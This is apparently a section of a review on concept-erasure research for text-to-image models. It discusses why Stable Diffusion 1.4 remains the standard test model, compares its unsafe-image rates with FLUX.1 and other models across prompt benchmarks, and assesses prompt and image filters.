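Stable Diffusion 1.4 was four years old in August 2026, but much of that year's work still depends on it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, *SafeDiffusion-R1* and SAE-Audit all ran their main tests on it, as did Chatthee and colleagues. Exceptions include EraseAnything++ and Differential Vector Erasure, which target FLUX.1, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, which covers FLUX.1 and several Stable Diffusion versions. These papers are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the field still relies on 1.4.

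One reason for the choice is that it makes methods easier to compare. Chatthee and colleagues built their method on ESD's code and could use official implementations for four of the seven methods they compared it with. They had to rewrite Concept Ablation and part of another method, but on a new model they would have had to adapt all seven. Another reason is that the experiments need less computing power. All the experiments in *CE-SDWV* can run on one consumer graphics card. SAE-Audit took about 1.5 hours on four data-centre GPUs for each combination of method and concept, or roughly 400 GPU-hours for the 67 combinations it audited, and a model the size of FLUX.1 would need far more.

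The habit extends to the concepts tested. Chatthee and colleagues point out that one earlier evaluation used only three celebrities, all white men, and only Van Gogh for artistic style. They chose a more varied set of four celebrities, along with four painters. They also withheld from every method the related concepts on which they would later measure damage. Otherwise, a method set to preserve Will Smith would get undue credit for sparing him when it erases Barack Obama.

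### Whether version 1.4 is typical

Zhang and colleagues ran six collections of unsafe prompts on eight open models, with one image per prompt and the same detectors throughout. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the second-highest rate of risky images on I2P but the second-lowest on the team's own prompts.

| Prompt collection | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| UnsafeDiffusion | 44.7% | 34.6% |
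| T2VSafetyBench | 52.0% | 46.8% |
| SafeSora | 58.9% | 45.4% |
| T2ISafety | 53.8% | 44.7% |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | 69.0% | 75.8% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks riskier than FLUX.1 on five of the six prompt sets. The exception is Zhang and colleagues' collection, which over-represents prompts that work on FLUX.1. I2P similarly over-represents prompts that work on Stable Diffusion, but T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora were made for video models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier. Their supplement only weakly supports this, at least for these two models, although Friedrich and colleagues found a similar trend with other prompts and a different classifier.

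Zhang and colleagues generated most models' pictures at 512 × 512 pixels, including those from XL, which its developers trained for about 1024 × 1024. XL's low rate on the new prompts may therefore also be partly due to poor image quality.

How the models compare also depends on the category of request. In the main test, explicit requests for pornography succeeded 97.6% of the time on version 1.4 and 95.5% on FLUX.1, but only 20.8% on PixArt-α. On weapons and conflict, PixArt-α had a higher rate than version 1.4. An erasure method that removes nudity from version 1.4 therefore addresses a problem that FLUX.1 shares but that PixArt-α has to a much smaller degree.

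Findings about why a method fails may carry over better than its success rate. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) found that CLIP's representations of unsafe words had little in common across seven categories. Many run-time methods rely on the opposite assumption, that these words share one direction, or a small set of directions, that can be removed from any prompt. In the study, removing a small set missed much of the unsafe content, and removing a large set distorted harmless prompts. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's vectors recognised 94.5% of unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms about subjects such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies.

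The same trends appeared in T5 and in a larger OpenCLIP encoder. Park and colleagues' method, which compares each prompt with pairs of unsafe and harmless phrases, also reduced unsafe images on XL, FLUX.1 and two newer models. It does not change the weights, which probably made it easier to transfer than methods that edit cross-attention.

Keeping an old test model is useful because its faults are well known, its training data was public, and a student can repeat an experiment on it cheaply. If every group moved to the latest model, researchers would have to re-create all the earlier methods on it for each new paper, and the FLUX.1 ports show how unreliable such baselines can be. A method that fails on version 1.4 is also unlikely to be worth an expensive test on another model.

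However, four years of tuning on version 1.4 favor methods that suit its CLIP encoder, its U-Net and its high starting rate of nudity. Fewer people will use it as better models replace it. Results are also less comparable than they seem, since the two benchmarks above used the same weights, yet MACE's reduction was 33.5% in one and 88% in the other. Version 1.4 makes sense as a first test, but a claim about image models in general needs testing on at least one other model with a different architecture and text encoder.

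### Closed services

Outsiders cannot edit the weights of a commercial service, so they cannot check whether an erasure method would work there, but they can compare its behaviour with that of open models. Webster obtained near-copies of training images from Midjourney v4, and Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 under-represented women in pictures of workers more than Stable Diffusion did. So memorisation and bias also occur in commercial models, but the extent of either in one system is a poor guide to its extent in another.

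For unsafe images, the gap may be even larger, because a service can filter both prompts and pictures. Zhang and colleagues added such filters to version 1.4. Averaged over 14 categories, the share of prompts that produced a risky image was 79.0% without a filter, 66.2% with a pornography detector and 51.0% with Q16. A list of forbidden words reduced it to 11.9%, and all the filters together reduced it to 8.9%. Prompts written to evade the filters raised the rates.

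The test overstates how well the word list works, because Zhang and colleagues drew the words from the same prompts they tested it on. The list also includes "cash", "bag" and "dark", so a service that relied on it would reject many ordinary requests.
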